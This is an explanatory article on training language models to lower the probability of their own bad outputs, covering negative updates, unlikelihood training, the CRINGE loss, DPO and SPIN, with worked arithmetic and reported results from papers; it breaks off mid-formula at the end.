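# Training a language model on its own mistakes as negative examples

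## How a model's own mistakes become training examples

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from them. Most of its training raises the probability of text that people wrote or approved. Training on negative examples lowers the probability of outputs that a developer has picked out as unwanted. In many current methods, these outputs come from the model itself. The developer has the model answer a question several times, identifies the bad answers, and lowers their probability.

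A negative example is an output that training makes less likely. A model's own mistake is a bad output sampled from the model being trained, or from a recent version of it. A negative update is a change to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) that lowers the probability of a chosen output. Such updates are common in the later stages of training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds them in machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge from a model, in training on people's preferences, and in reinforcement learning. They also raise questions that ordinary training does not. Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, which may also be bad. It is unclear whether a model learns more from its own mistakes than from mistakes taken from another model or made up for the purpose. Some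 mistakes also never appear in the samples, or appear but are judged to be good answers.

### Tokens, logits and the probability of an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

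p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, so when one token loses probability, others gain it. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 0.7 to a single logit roughly doubles that token's odds against each of the others.

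The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with probability 0.36. Because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, practitioners add logarithms instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard code, a few lines that sum the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and multiply the sum by a score for the answer. An answer of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability below one in a billion. Making that exact string rarer would achieve nothing, since the model was already unlikely to repeat it. A negative update is useful only because it changes the probabilities of tokens and phrases that also appear in other answers.

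### What imitation leaves out

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, raises the probability of each token in a huge body of text, given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of good example answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the updates of all the common training methods as the direction that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token in every text. They conclude that a pretrained model "cannot distinguish preferred from dispreferred outputs". This describes the training signal exactly, but it seems too strong as a claim about what the model has absorbed, because ordinary text is full of corrections, retractions and bad reviews.

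Imitation also lowers the probability of other outputs, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it lowers them according to how likely they are, regardless of quality. Suppose a training text answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra". The update lowers the probability of "Sydney", which is wrong, and of "The", which could have begun a good sentence ending in "Canberra". If the model gave both the same probability, both lose the same amount. The calculation also never includes the model's own answers. It uses only the probability the model gave to each next token of the training text, given the tokens before it in that text. A model could have a habit of adding a false detail to the end of every reply, and imitation would expose that habit only by accident.

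The opening chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book draws a similar contrast. Instruction fine-tuning updates the model on each token towards a specific response, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback rates whole responses and also shows the model which kinds to avoid.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is an intermediate method that samples the model's answers and trains the model to imitate only the correct ones. In the scheme of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, correct answers have a coefficient of 1 and wrong answers have a coefficient of 0. The wrong answers are filtered out, so they don't directly change the parameters. An answer becomes a negative example when its coefficient is negative.

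### Sampling, grading, loss and update

However much the methods differ in detail, each goes through four steps: sample an output, grade it, choose a loss, and update the parameters.

The developer collects answers to a set of prompts. The answers are on-policy if they come from the current model ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions) and off-policy if they come from an older version, a different model, or a person. Generating text is slow, so a training system commonly produces a large batch of answers and then makes several updates with it. By the last update, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model, which makes them somewhat off-policy. Lambert describes the usual correction, which weights each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the system sampled it.

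Some developers drop answers that have become too stale. The training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did this only for answers with a negative score. *CARM* (2026) reports a test of that restriction on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, using its own measure of staleness instead of DeepSeek's. Dropping stale answers with either positive or negative scores gave an average of 75.63% on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 60.28% when only the negative ones were dropped. On a programming benchmark, the figures were 50.58% and 42.22%. The test covers only one model, but the gaps are large and suggest that old correct answers can also pull the model in a direction that no longer suits it.

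Grading determines which outputs count as mistakes. People can do it, usually by comparing two answers and choosing the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which can then score millions of new answers. In mathematics and programming, a short program can check the final result against a known solution or run tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Another language model can grade answers against a written list of criteria, and a model can even grade its own answers. All of these graders make errors, which can turn a good answer into a negative example.

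Graders also differ in whether they score each step of a solution or only the whole. A process grader scores each step. With an outcome grader, every token in a wrong answer receives the same penalty, including the tokens in correct steps before the error. Much of reinforcement learning also makes scores relative by subtracting an average from each one. If four answers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.85 and the last answer becomes a negative example, though it would be a positive one if the other three had scored lower than it. So what this literature calls a mistake may be an answer that most readers would accept.

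The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it determines how a grade changes the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, give the two basic forms. The positive loss is −log p of a good answer, which shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. The negative loss is +log p of a bad answer, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Most methods used in practice combine the two, with various weights.

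The update then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. Lambert describes the change as proportional to a score multiplied by the gradient of log p, which is the direction that makes the output more likely fastest. A positive score makes the output more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) splits the same quantity into four parts: the gradient, the score, a probability in the denominator that rescales the step, and a mask that switches the update off where it looks unsafe.

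### The structured perceptron

Learning from a model's own wrong guesses is much older than large language models. A clear early example in language processing is *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (Collins, 2002), in which a program learned to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The program kept one number for each sequence of three labels and one for each pairing of a word with a label. It scored a labelled sentence by adding up the numbers for all the sequences and pairings in it.

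All the numbers start at zero. For each training sentence, the program finds the labelling with the highest score, its current best guess, and compares it with the right labelling. If the two agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the program adds 1 for each feature of the right labelling and subtracts 1 for each feature of its own guess. Collins's example is "the man saw the dog". The right labels are determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, but the program guesses that "saw" is a noun. It then raises the number for "saw" as a verb and those for the three runs of labels that include this verb. It lowers the number for "saw" as a noun and those for the three runs that include the false noun. Everything the two labellings share cancels out, so the number for "the" as a determiner doesn't change. The right labelling gains 4 points and the wrong one loses 4, so if the wrong one had led by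 less than 8, it no longer beats the right one.

Collins proved a limit on the number of mistakes this program can make in training. Suppose that some setting of the numbers, scaled to length 1, scores every right labelling above every wrong one by a margin of at least δ, and that the features of a right and a wrong labelling are never more than R apart. Then the program makes at most R²/δ² mistakes, however many passes it makes over the data. This limit does not depend on the number of possible labellings, which grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. The program can therefore ignore nearly all the wrong labellings and still learn to make no mistakes on its training set.

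The proof requires the mistakes to be the program's own. Each correction moves the numbers at least δ further in the good direction, so after k mistakes their length is at least kδ. The square of their length also grows by at most R² per mistake. Together, these two facts limit the number of mistakes. The second holds because the penalised labelling scored at least as high as the right one under the current numbers. If the program had instead subtracted the features of an invented error that it already ranked below the right labelling, this step of the argument would fail. The theorem covers only simple scoring rules like this one and does not carry over to a neural network. Still, it gives a precise reason why a learner's own current errors might be the ones worth correcting.

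On a standard set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, Collins's program mislabelled 2.89% of words, while a maximum-entropy model, which learns by raising the probability of the right labels, mislabelled 3.28%. The negative examples don't account for all of this improvement, because Collins also averaged the program's weights over the whole course of training. Without averaging, the program mislabelled 3.68% of words in the development data, compared with 3.28% again for the maximum-entropy model.

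The perceptron subtracts the wrong answer and adds the right one in the same update. Training a language model often allows only the subtraction, because the grader can tell that an answer is wrong but can't supply a right one to add.

### The negative update for one token

To see what happens then, take a single token y that the developer wants to make less likely. From the softmax formula,

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(u))

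Raising z(y) a little increases log p(y) at the rate 1 − p(y). Raising the logit of any other token v decreases log p(y) at the rate p(v). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the same result for all tokens at once as a matrix. A negative update moves against these rates, with a step size η:

- the logit of y changes by −η(1 − p(y))
- the logit of every other token v changes by +ηp(v)

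The changes add up to zero. Whatever y loses in logit, the other tokens receive, each in proportion to the probability it already had.

In this example, the model has four possible next tokens. A is wrong and has probability 0.50, B is right and has 0.30, C has 0.15, and D has 0.05. The step size is 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Penalising A lowers its logit by 0.50 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Multiplying each old probability by e to the power of its logit change gives about 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053. Dividing these by their total, 0.935, gives the new probabilities in the fourth column of the table. The last column shows the result of imitating B with the same step size instead.

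| Token | Before | Change in logit when A is penalised | After penalising A | After imitating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| B (right) | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The right token, B, is now the most likely, although nothing in the update identified it as right. It moved into first place because it was already second. B held 60% of the probability outside A but received about 76% of what A lost. If D were the right token instead, the update would be the same, because it depends only on A being wrong. D would rise only from 0.05 to 0.06, and B, now a wrong token, would still become the most likely. Imitating D would have raised it to about 0.16 in one step. A negative example marks a token to avoid, and what replaces that token depends on the probabilities the model already had.

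Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, regard this as a strength. A model that learned a lot in earlier training often has a sound second choice, and a penalty makes that choice more likely without pushing the model towards any particular answer. They also point to the factor 1 − p(y), which shrinks the penalty on tokens the model is nearly sure of. A wrong solution contains plenty of correct grammar and arithmetic, and an outcome grader penalises all of it, but a token with probability 0.99 loses only 0.01 from its logit, so its probability barely moves. Correct tokens that the model was unsure of are less protected. The benefit to the second choice also depends on the penalised token having been likely to begin with, as A was. *SPS* (2026) explains that when the penalised token was already very unlikely, most of the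 gain goes to the single most likely token, whether or not that token is any good.

Training changes parameters, and each parameter affects many logits in many contexts, so training cannot set each logit separately as the arithmetic above assumes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland that combines this arithmetic with a kernel, a factor that measures how strongly an update made for one prompt shifts the logits for another. Because of these shifts, a penalty on one false answer can discourage similar falsehoods elsewhere, but it can also discourage true statements that resemble them.

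The redistribution in the table is real, but a single step is also a poor guide to where a model ends up after a long run that includes positive updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues took the answers a model gave at the end of training and checked, at intervals during training, whether the negative part of each update pushed the model towards those answers. With a method that trains only on unwanted answers, it did so at every checkpoint, in runs of 70 steps on two small Llama models. With PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, they found no steady push of this kind, and the negative updates mostly offset the positive ones.

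### A loss without a lower bound

As the probability p of a good answer approaches 1, the positive loss, −log p, approaches 0 and its push on the answer's logit fades. The negative loss, log p, falls without limit as p approaches 0. Cutting the probability of a bad token from 0.50 to 0.01 reduces the loss by about 3.9. Cutting it again to 0.0001 reduces the loss by a further 4.6, though hardly any reader would notice the difference in the model's output.

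The push also grows with each repeated update. In the example, A's logit falls by 0.50 at the first step, 0.68 at the second and 0.85 at the third. A's probability is 0.32 after the first step, 0.15 after the second and 0.04 after the third. By the third step, C and D are losing probability too, and B has three quarters of the total. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* observes that many such methods amount to ordinary training with the sign of the learning rate reversed, and that they lack ordinary training's convergence guarantees. If nothing stops the training, the model can keep changing long after the mistake is gone, and the damage spreads through the shared parameters to text that had nothing wrong with it.

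The update therefore needs a limit. One common method is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy made before the training. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have since turned this penalty off. Another method, clipping, compares a token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. With a 20% limit, clipping stops pushing down a penalised token sampled at 0.50 once its probability falls below 0.40. A third method gives the update a weight that shrinks as the bad answer becomes less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe such a weight in negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that compares the answer's probability with its probability under the original model.

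On-policy sampling by itself weakens the average penalty on a bad token as the token becomes rare. A token with probability 0.01 appears in only about one sample in a hundred, and it can be penalised only when it appears. This holds even when the loss uses log p. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss built on p instead, which adds a factor of p(y) to the update, so the push on the bad token is p(y)(1 − p(y)) and also shrinks as the token becomes rare. When the loss uses log p and the bad answers come from a fixed list, each pass penalises them again at nearly full strength, including those the model would no longer give.

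## Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of chosen tokens with a loss whose effect shrinks as their probability falls. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition, which was common in model-generated text at the time. Unlike the errors targeted in most later uses of the method, repetition is easy to detect, because a short program can find every repeated phrase and identify the exact words to penalise.

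### Why the models of 2019 repeated themselves

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. With either method, language models in 2019 tended to repeat themselves. One model, asked to continue a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

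Welleck and colleagues measured repetition in a 16-layer network they had trained on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it 50 words of an article, had it write 100 more, and counted the four-word sequences that duplicated others in the same continuation. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in the human originals. Even when the model read human text and predicted only the next word, 62% of its predictions had appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the actual next words.

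Their paper calls the cause "currently unknown" and lists several candidates, including the network's architecture and a natural tendency of language, but it attributes the problem mainly to imitation. Imitation rewards a high probability for the next human word but depends little on which word ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only the first. Imitation also uses only human text, so after one mistake the model is continuing a kind of passage that was rare in its training.

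The main evidence for this diagnosis is that a different loss reduced the repetition. That doesn't establish the cause, because the new loss could have worked for other reasons. The decoding method clearly mattered too. When the same network drew each word at random from the most likely ones, up to a total probability of 0.9, only 1.5% of sequences were repeated.

### The loss and its gradient

For each unwanted token c, the unlikelihood loss is

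−log(1 − p(c))

Unlike the plain negative loss, log p(c), it has a minimum, which is 0 when p(c) is 0.

The gradient follows from softmax in two steps. Raising the logit z(c) raises p(c) at the rate p(c)(1 − p(c)), and raising p(c) raises the loss at the rate 1/(1 − p(c)). Multiplied together, these give p(c). Raising the logit of another token v lowers p(c) at the rate p(c)p(v), so it lowers the loss at the rate p(c)p(v)/(1 − p(c)). With a step size η, the update therefore makes these changes:

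- the logit of c changes by −ηp(c)
- the logit of every other token v changes by +ηp(v) × p(c)/(1 − p(c))

The unlikelihood update is the plain negative update multiplied by p(c)/(1 − p(c)), the odds of the unwanted token. In the earlier example with four tokens, A's probability starts at 0.50, where the odds are 1, so the first step is the same with either loss. After two more steps, A's probability is 0.17 with unlikelihood and 0.04 with the plain update.

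| Probability of the unwanted token | Change in its logit, plain negative update | Change in its logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

The unlikelihood update is close to zero when the model gives the penalised token a low probability, which makes it safer to use with a fixed list of bad outputs. The update is strongest when that probability is high. This helps when the model is confidently wrong, but does harm when the penalised token is a comma or an "of" that the model was right to predict confidently.

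The unlikelihood loss can grow without limit, but its gradient on the logits can't. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves that the absolute changes to all the logits add up to twice the probability of the unwanted tokens, so they can't exceed 2. Some recent work nevertheless describes an explosion at high probabilities. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that the odds of a token with probability 0.99 are 99, and conclude that the gradient on the other logits grows about a hundredfold and tends to infinity. But the other tokens share a total probability of only 0.01, so the gradients on their logits add up to 99 times 0.01, or 0.99. The danger comes from many strong pushes on harmless tokens, all acting on the same parameters.

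### Penalising human text and generated text

Welleck and colleagues used the loss in two ways, and only one of them trains on the model's own mistakes.

The token-level version is applied during ordinary training on human text. At each position, it penalizes the probability the model gives to every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the true next word. The full loss adds this penalty to the usual imitation loss. The model generates no text in this process, and both the context and the penalized words come from human writing. The penalty barely affects many of those words because the model already gave them a low probability, and the gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

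In the sequence-level version, the model writes a 100-word continuation by greedy decoding, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated phrase. The penalised words are the model's own mistakes, in contexts it produced. Because generation is slow, Welleck and colleagues used this version only for a short fine-tuning of 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 in the main training. About half of the fine-tuning updates used the ordinary token-level training.

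The table gives their results on test articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Imitation, then sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
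| Token-level, then sequence-level penalty | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Sequence-level fine-tuning alone cut repetition further than the token-level penalty did, without raising perplexity. The improvement may not come from using the model's own mistakes, because the two methods also penalise different things. The token-level method penalises single words, while the sequence-level method penalises repeated phrases, which are what the test counts. A fair comparison would have needed a third model, penalised for repeated phrases in some other model's text.

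Unlikelihood fine-tuning also reduced repetition in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained. Repetition under greedy decoding fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles left it at 46.0%. In this case the penalty worsened perplexity, which ended at 18.49 compared with 15.82 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Welleck and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two continuations of the same passage was more natural. The crowdworkers chose the model with both penalties over the imitation model 82% of the time. They chose the model with only the token-level penalty over the imitation model 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant. The study also compared the model with both penalties to two fixes that leave training unchanged, random sampling and a ban on repeating any four-word sequence. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties 59%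 of the time over random sampling and 60% over the ban, but neither result was statistically significant. A group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time over random sampling and 74% over the ban.

In an appendix to the paper, penalising words at random gave some of the benefit of penalising repeated ones, provided that only a small share of words was penalised. Penalising a random 10% of the words in each continuation reduced greedy repetition on the validation articles from 42.9% to 25.3%. In text this repetitive, a word picked at random often belongs to a repeated phrase, which probably explains part of the gain. Penalising 90% of the words left greedy repetition at 43.4% and halved the number of different words the model used.

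### Contradictions in dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to chatbots. They used the chatbot's own replies as negative examples for faults that a program can count, such as repetition. On a set of long answers to questions, the share of repeated phrases within a reply fell from 61.7% to 5.5%. They also penalised words in proportion to how much the chatbot overused them compared with human speech. With a strong enough penalty, the most common words fell from 49% of the chatbot's output to the human level of 40%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

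No simple rule detects a contradiction, so Li and colleagues took their negative examples of contradictions from an existing collection of labelled sentence pairs from conversations between people, not from the chatbot's output. The 110,000 examples were the contradicting sentences, such as "I love running" after a speaker has said that they don't like running.

Before this training, the chatbot gave a harmless, unrelated sentence a higher probability than a contradiction in only 18% of test pairs. The penalty raised this to 78%. The perplexity of contradicting sentences rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary chat rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. When the test placed the sentences in whole conversations, the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 69.8%. In both tests, the model ranked human-written sentences from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't show how often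 the chatbot still contradicted itself in its own replies.

### Rewards for whole texts and the CRINGE loss

The unlikelihood loss needs a list of bad tokens, but some faults belong to a text as a whole. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, give the example of a high score from a toxicity classifier. They addressed this problem with reinforcement learning, which they tested on repetition. Each continuation received a reward of 1 minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. Training then subtracted the batch's average reward, so continuations more repetitive than average became negative examples.

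Training alternated this step with imitation and sequence-level unlikelihood. On a small GPT-2 model, repetition under greedy decoding was 5.6% with imitation and unlikelihood, 3.2% with imitation and the reward, and as low as 0.5% with all three. When the models instead sampled words from the top 90% of the probability mass, repetition was about 0.6% with or without the reward. Lagutin and colleagues also found that PPO made perplexity unstable and that separate rewards for each token worked less well than one reward for the whole text.

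Unlikelihood training also doesn't control which tokens gain the probability that a bad token loses. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) address this in *The CRINGE Loss* by pairing each bad token c with an alternative a, drawn from the other tokens that the model ranks highest. The loss is log(1 + exp(z(c) − z(a))). A gradient step lowers the logit of c and raises that of a by the same amount, p(c)/(p(c) + p(a)) times the step size, and doesn't change the other logits. In the four-token example, the bad token A has probability 0.50 and B has 0.30. If B is the alternative and the step size is 1, A's logit falls by 0.625 and B's rises by the same amount. The alternative may be wrong because it comes from the model's own ranking, and Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to supply reasonable candidates.

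The first round of CRINGE training used labelled examples of bad replies. The model then answered the training prompts again, a classifier labelled its answers as good or bad, and a second round added these answers, including the model's own mistakes, to the training data. In a test with toxic prompts, the classifier judged 59.4% of replies safe for a 400-million-parameter chatbot without this training, 86.7% with unlikelihood training, 94.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after two.

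The last figure should be treated with some caution because the same classifier scored the test and labelled the new training examples, though Adolphs and colleagues found similar results with a separate toxicity detector. Safe replies can also be poor ones. For example, the trained chatbot answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way and asking whether they had any pets. In open conversation, measured by word overlap with human replies, the further round brought no overall gain, and the score on unfamiliar topics fell from 18.4 to 17.8.

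### Unlikelihood losses in 2026

These experiments used models that are very small by present standards, and most training on bad outputs now uses preference pairs or reinforcement learning. The unlikelihood loss still has smaller uses. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) uses it as a baseline for reducing repetition in pruned models, which are models shrunk by removing parameters. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) tries it as one of three extra penalties in preference training. The penalty applies to the greedy answer of a frozen reference model, but only when the model being trained scores the rejected answer above the preferred one.

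Zhang's study is the closest recent counterpart to the original work, because a program can detect the errors. The model translates sentences into formal diagrams of their meaning. At each position in the training data, the program checks the model's 32 most likely next tokens, and the loss penalises those that would break the rules of the notation. After a tenth of the training, the penalty had raised the diagrams' accuracy score by 3.6 to 11.0 points, depending on the amount of data. Little of this gain remained by the end of training. With 600 training sentences, the average gain over five runs was 0.74 points, and individual runs ranged from a drop of 4.15 to a gain of 5.01. Imitation alone had cut the probability of forbidden tokens from 14% to below 2% in the first sixth of training. The penalty's gradient shrinks with that probability, so the penalty had little left to correct.

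Most errors are harder to locate. Suppose a model writes that the Treaty of Versailles dates from 1920 (it dates from 1919). A grader may know that the sentence is false without knowing which token is wrong. If the model gave "1920" a probability of 0.30 and the "of" in the treaty's name a probability of 0.99, penalizing every token lowers the logit of "of" by 0.99 and the logit of "1920" by only 0.30.

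Mu and colleagues ran into this difficulty with mathematics. They collected 50,000 wrong solutions from a lightly trained copy of the model, choosing those to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and penalised every token in them. They weighted the penalty at only 0.0001. Tripling that weight cut the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME from 35.4% to 26.7%. Even at the chosen weight, the penalty made little difference. Across six benchmarks, the model solved 25.6% of problems with the penalty and 26.2% without it. After further reinforcement learning, it scored 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, ended at 41.3% with or without the penalty.

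A more selective penalty has done better. *Pivot-SD* (Kim, Hong et al., 2026) trains diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill in its positions in any order. The method selects the ten tokens in each answer that most reduce the model's uncertainty about the positions still blank. Training raises the probability of these tokens in correct answers and applies unlikelihood to them in wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 31.4% to 37.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 75.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. When training covered all the blank positions at the selected steps, the scores were 35.0% on MATH and 74.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the GSM8K score before this training. That comparison changes the positive updates as well as the penalties, so it can't show how much penalising harmless tokens contributed to the lower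 scores.

In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to penalize without checking any answers. The model writes an instruction that would make it reason badly, for example by being careless. They penalize a token in the model's normal answer only if this instruction makes the token more likely, in proportion to the increase. They also replace the loss with 1/(2 − p), whose gradient on the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². This gradient approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, so the penalty again has little effect on tokens with probability near 1. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7.5 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 6.0 points for one with 8 billion.

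The penalised tokens may not have been reasoning errors. Irrelevant Wikipedia articles, used in place of the bad instruction, worked about as well. By the paper's own measure, the average style token still received 2.6 to 3.5 times the weight of the average task-relevant token. The 4-billion-parameter model also used words such as "Wait" about twice as often after training, so the gain may come from more frequent checking rather than from removing particular mistakes.

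## Preference pairs in which the model's own answer is rejected

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as preferred and the other as rejected. The developer trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. As in Collins's perceptron, the update penalizes the mistake and also provides a replacement for it.

### The DPO loss

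In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to simplify the usual two-stage method of training on people's preferences. The developer first fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, assuming that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The developer then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

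For any given reward, the model that does best under this penalty has a known form:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the formula also gives the reward in terms of the model, as β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the assumption about people's choices gives the DPO loss:

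−log σ( β log[p(w)/p_ref(w)] − β log[p(l)/p_ref(l)] )

The developer no longer needs a reward model, only the pairs and two copies of the language model, one of them frozen. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it also shrinks when both become less likely but the rejected one falls faster. This effect is known as likelihood displacement.

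Writing r̂(y) for β log[p(y)/p_ref(y)], a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) × [∇ log p(w) − ∇ log p(l)]

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the two answers open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, as those for the shared labels did in the perceptron. The σ factor is the weight of the pair, which the table gives for two values of β.

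| Gain of the preferred answer over the rejected one, in log-probability | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected answer has become more likely relative to the preferred one than it was under the reference model, and the least to pairs the model has already learned to separate. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The larger β is, the less the model moves from the reference before the weight fades.

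The weight depends on how much the relative probability of the two answers has changed during training, so a pair can have a low weight and a low loss while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Suppose the rejected answer starts out e^50 times as likely as the preferred one, which can easily happen when one answer is much longer than the other. With β at 0.1, by the time the two are equally likely, the weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.007 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.007. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely reverses the order of two answers that the reference model ranks wrongly.

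Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the reference model writes both answers and people choose between them, so the rejected answer is the model's own. They note that in practice developers would rather reuse public collections of comparisons, whose answers often come from other models. Several methods from late 2023 and early 2024 again used the model's own answers, but without human judges.

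### SPIN

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs only the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues have the model answer each prompt in the dataset, then treat the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. The model trained on these pairs answers the prompts again to start the next round. Each round is DPO with the previous round's model as the reference, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out.

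One prompt asked how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer about lacking current data. The model answered that 55% of commuters drove, 23% took public transport, 12% cycled and 10% walked, figures it had probably made up. After one round of training, the model described the city's transport in general terms, without percentages.

Over four rounds with 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Further training on the first round's answers helped less than a second round with fresh ones. The preferred answers came from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced, so the experiment shows a small model moving towards the answers of stronger ones. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the preferred answers human and stress that SPIN needs no stronger model.

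### When the model's answer is as good as the human one

SPIN has no grader, so it assumes that the dataset's answer is better in every pair. This is reasonable for a weak model but less so as the model improves. If the two answers are identical, the two halves of the update cancel and the pair has no effect. If they differ but are equally good, the update still makes the model's answer less likely. For example, it penalizes a correct two-line solution to an arithmetic problem when the dataset's solution takes five lines.

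At the start of each round, the model is identical to the reference, so every pair has a weight of 0.50 and these penalties cancel when averaged over many samples. In the earlier example of four tokens, A has probability 0.50. Half the samples are A, and penalising A lowers its logit by 0.50. The other half are B, C or D, and penalising any of these raises A's logit by 0.50. The average change is zero, and the same calculation gives zero for the other three tokens. Without a grader, then, the average direction of the first step comes entirely from imitating the preferred answers. The rejected answers start to affect the average only once the model differs from the version that wrote them.

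Chen and colleagues also prove where the process stops. If training found the exact minimum of the loss in each round, the new probability of every answer would be proportional to

p_old × (p_data / p_old)^(1/β)

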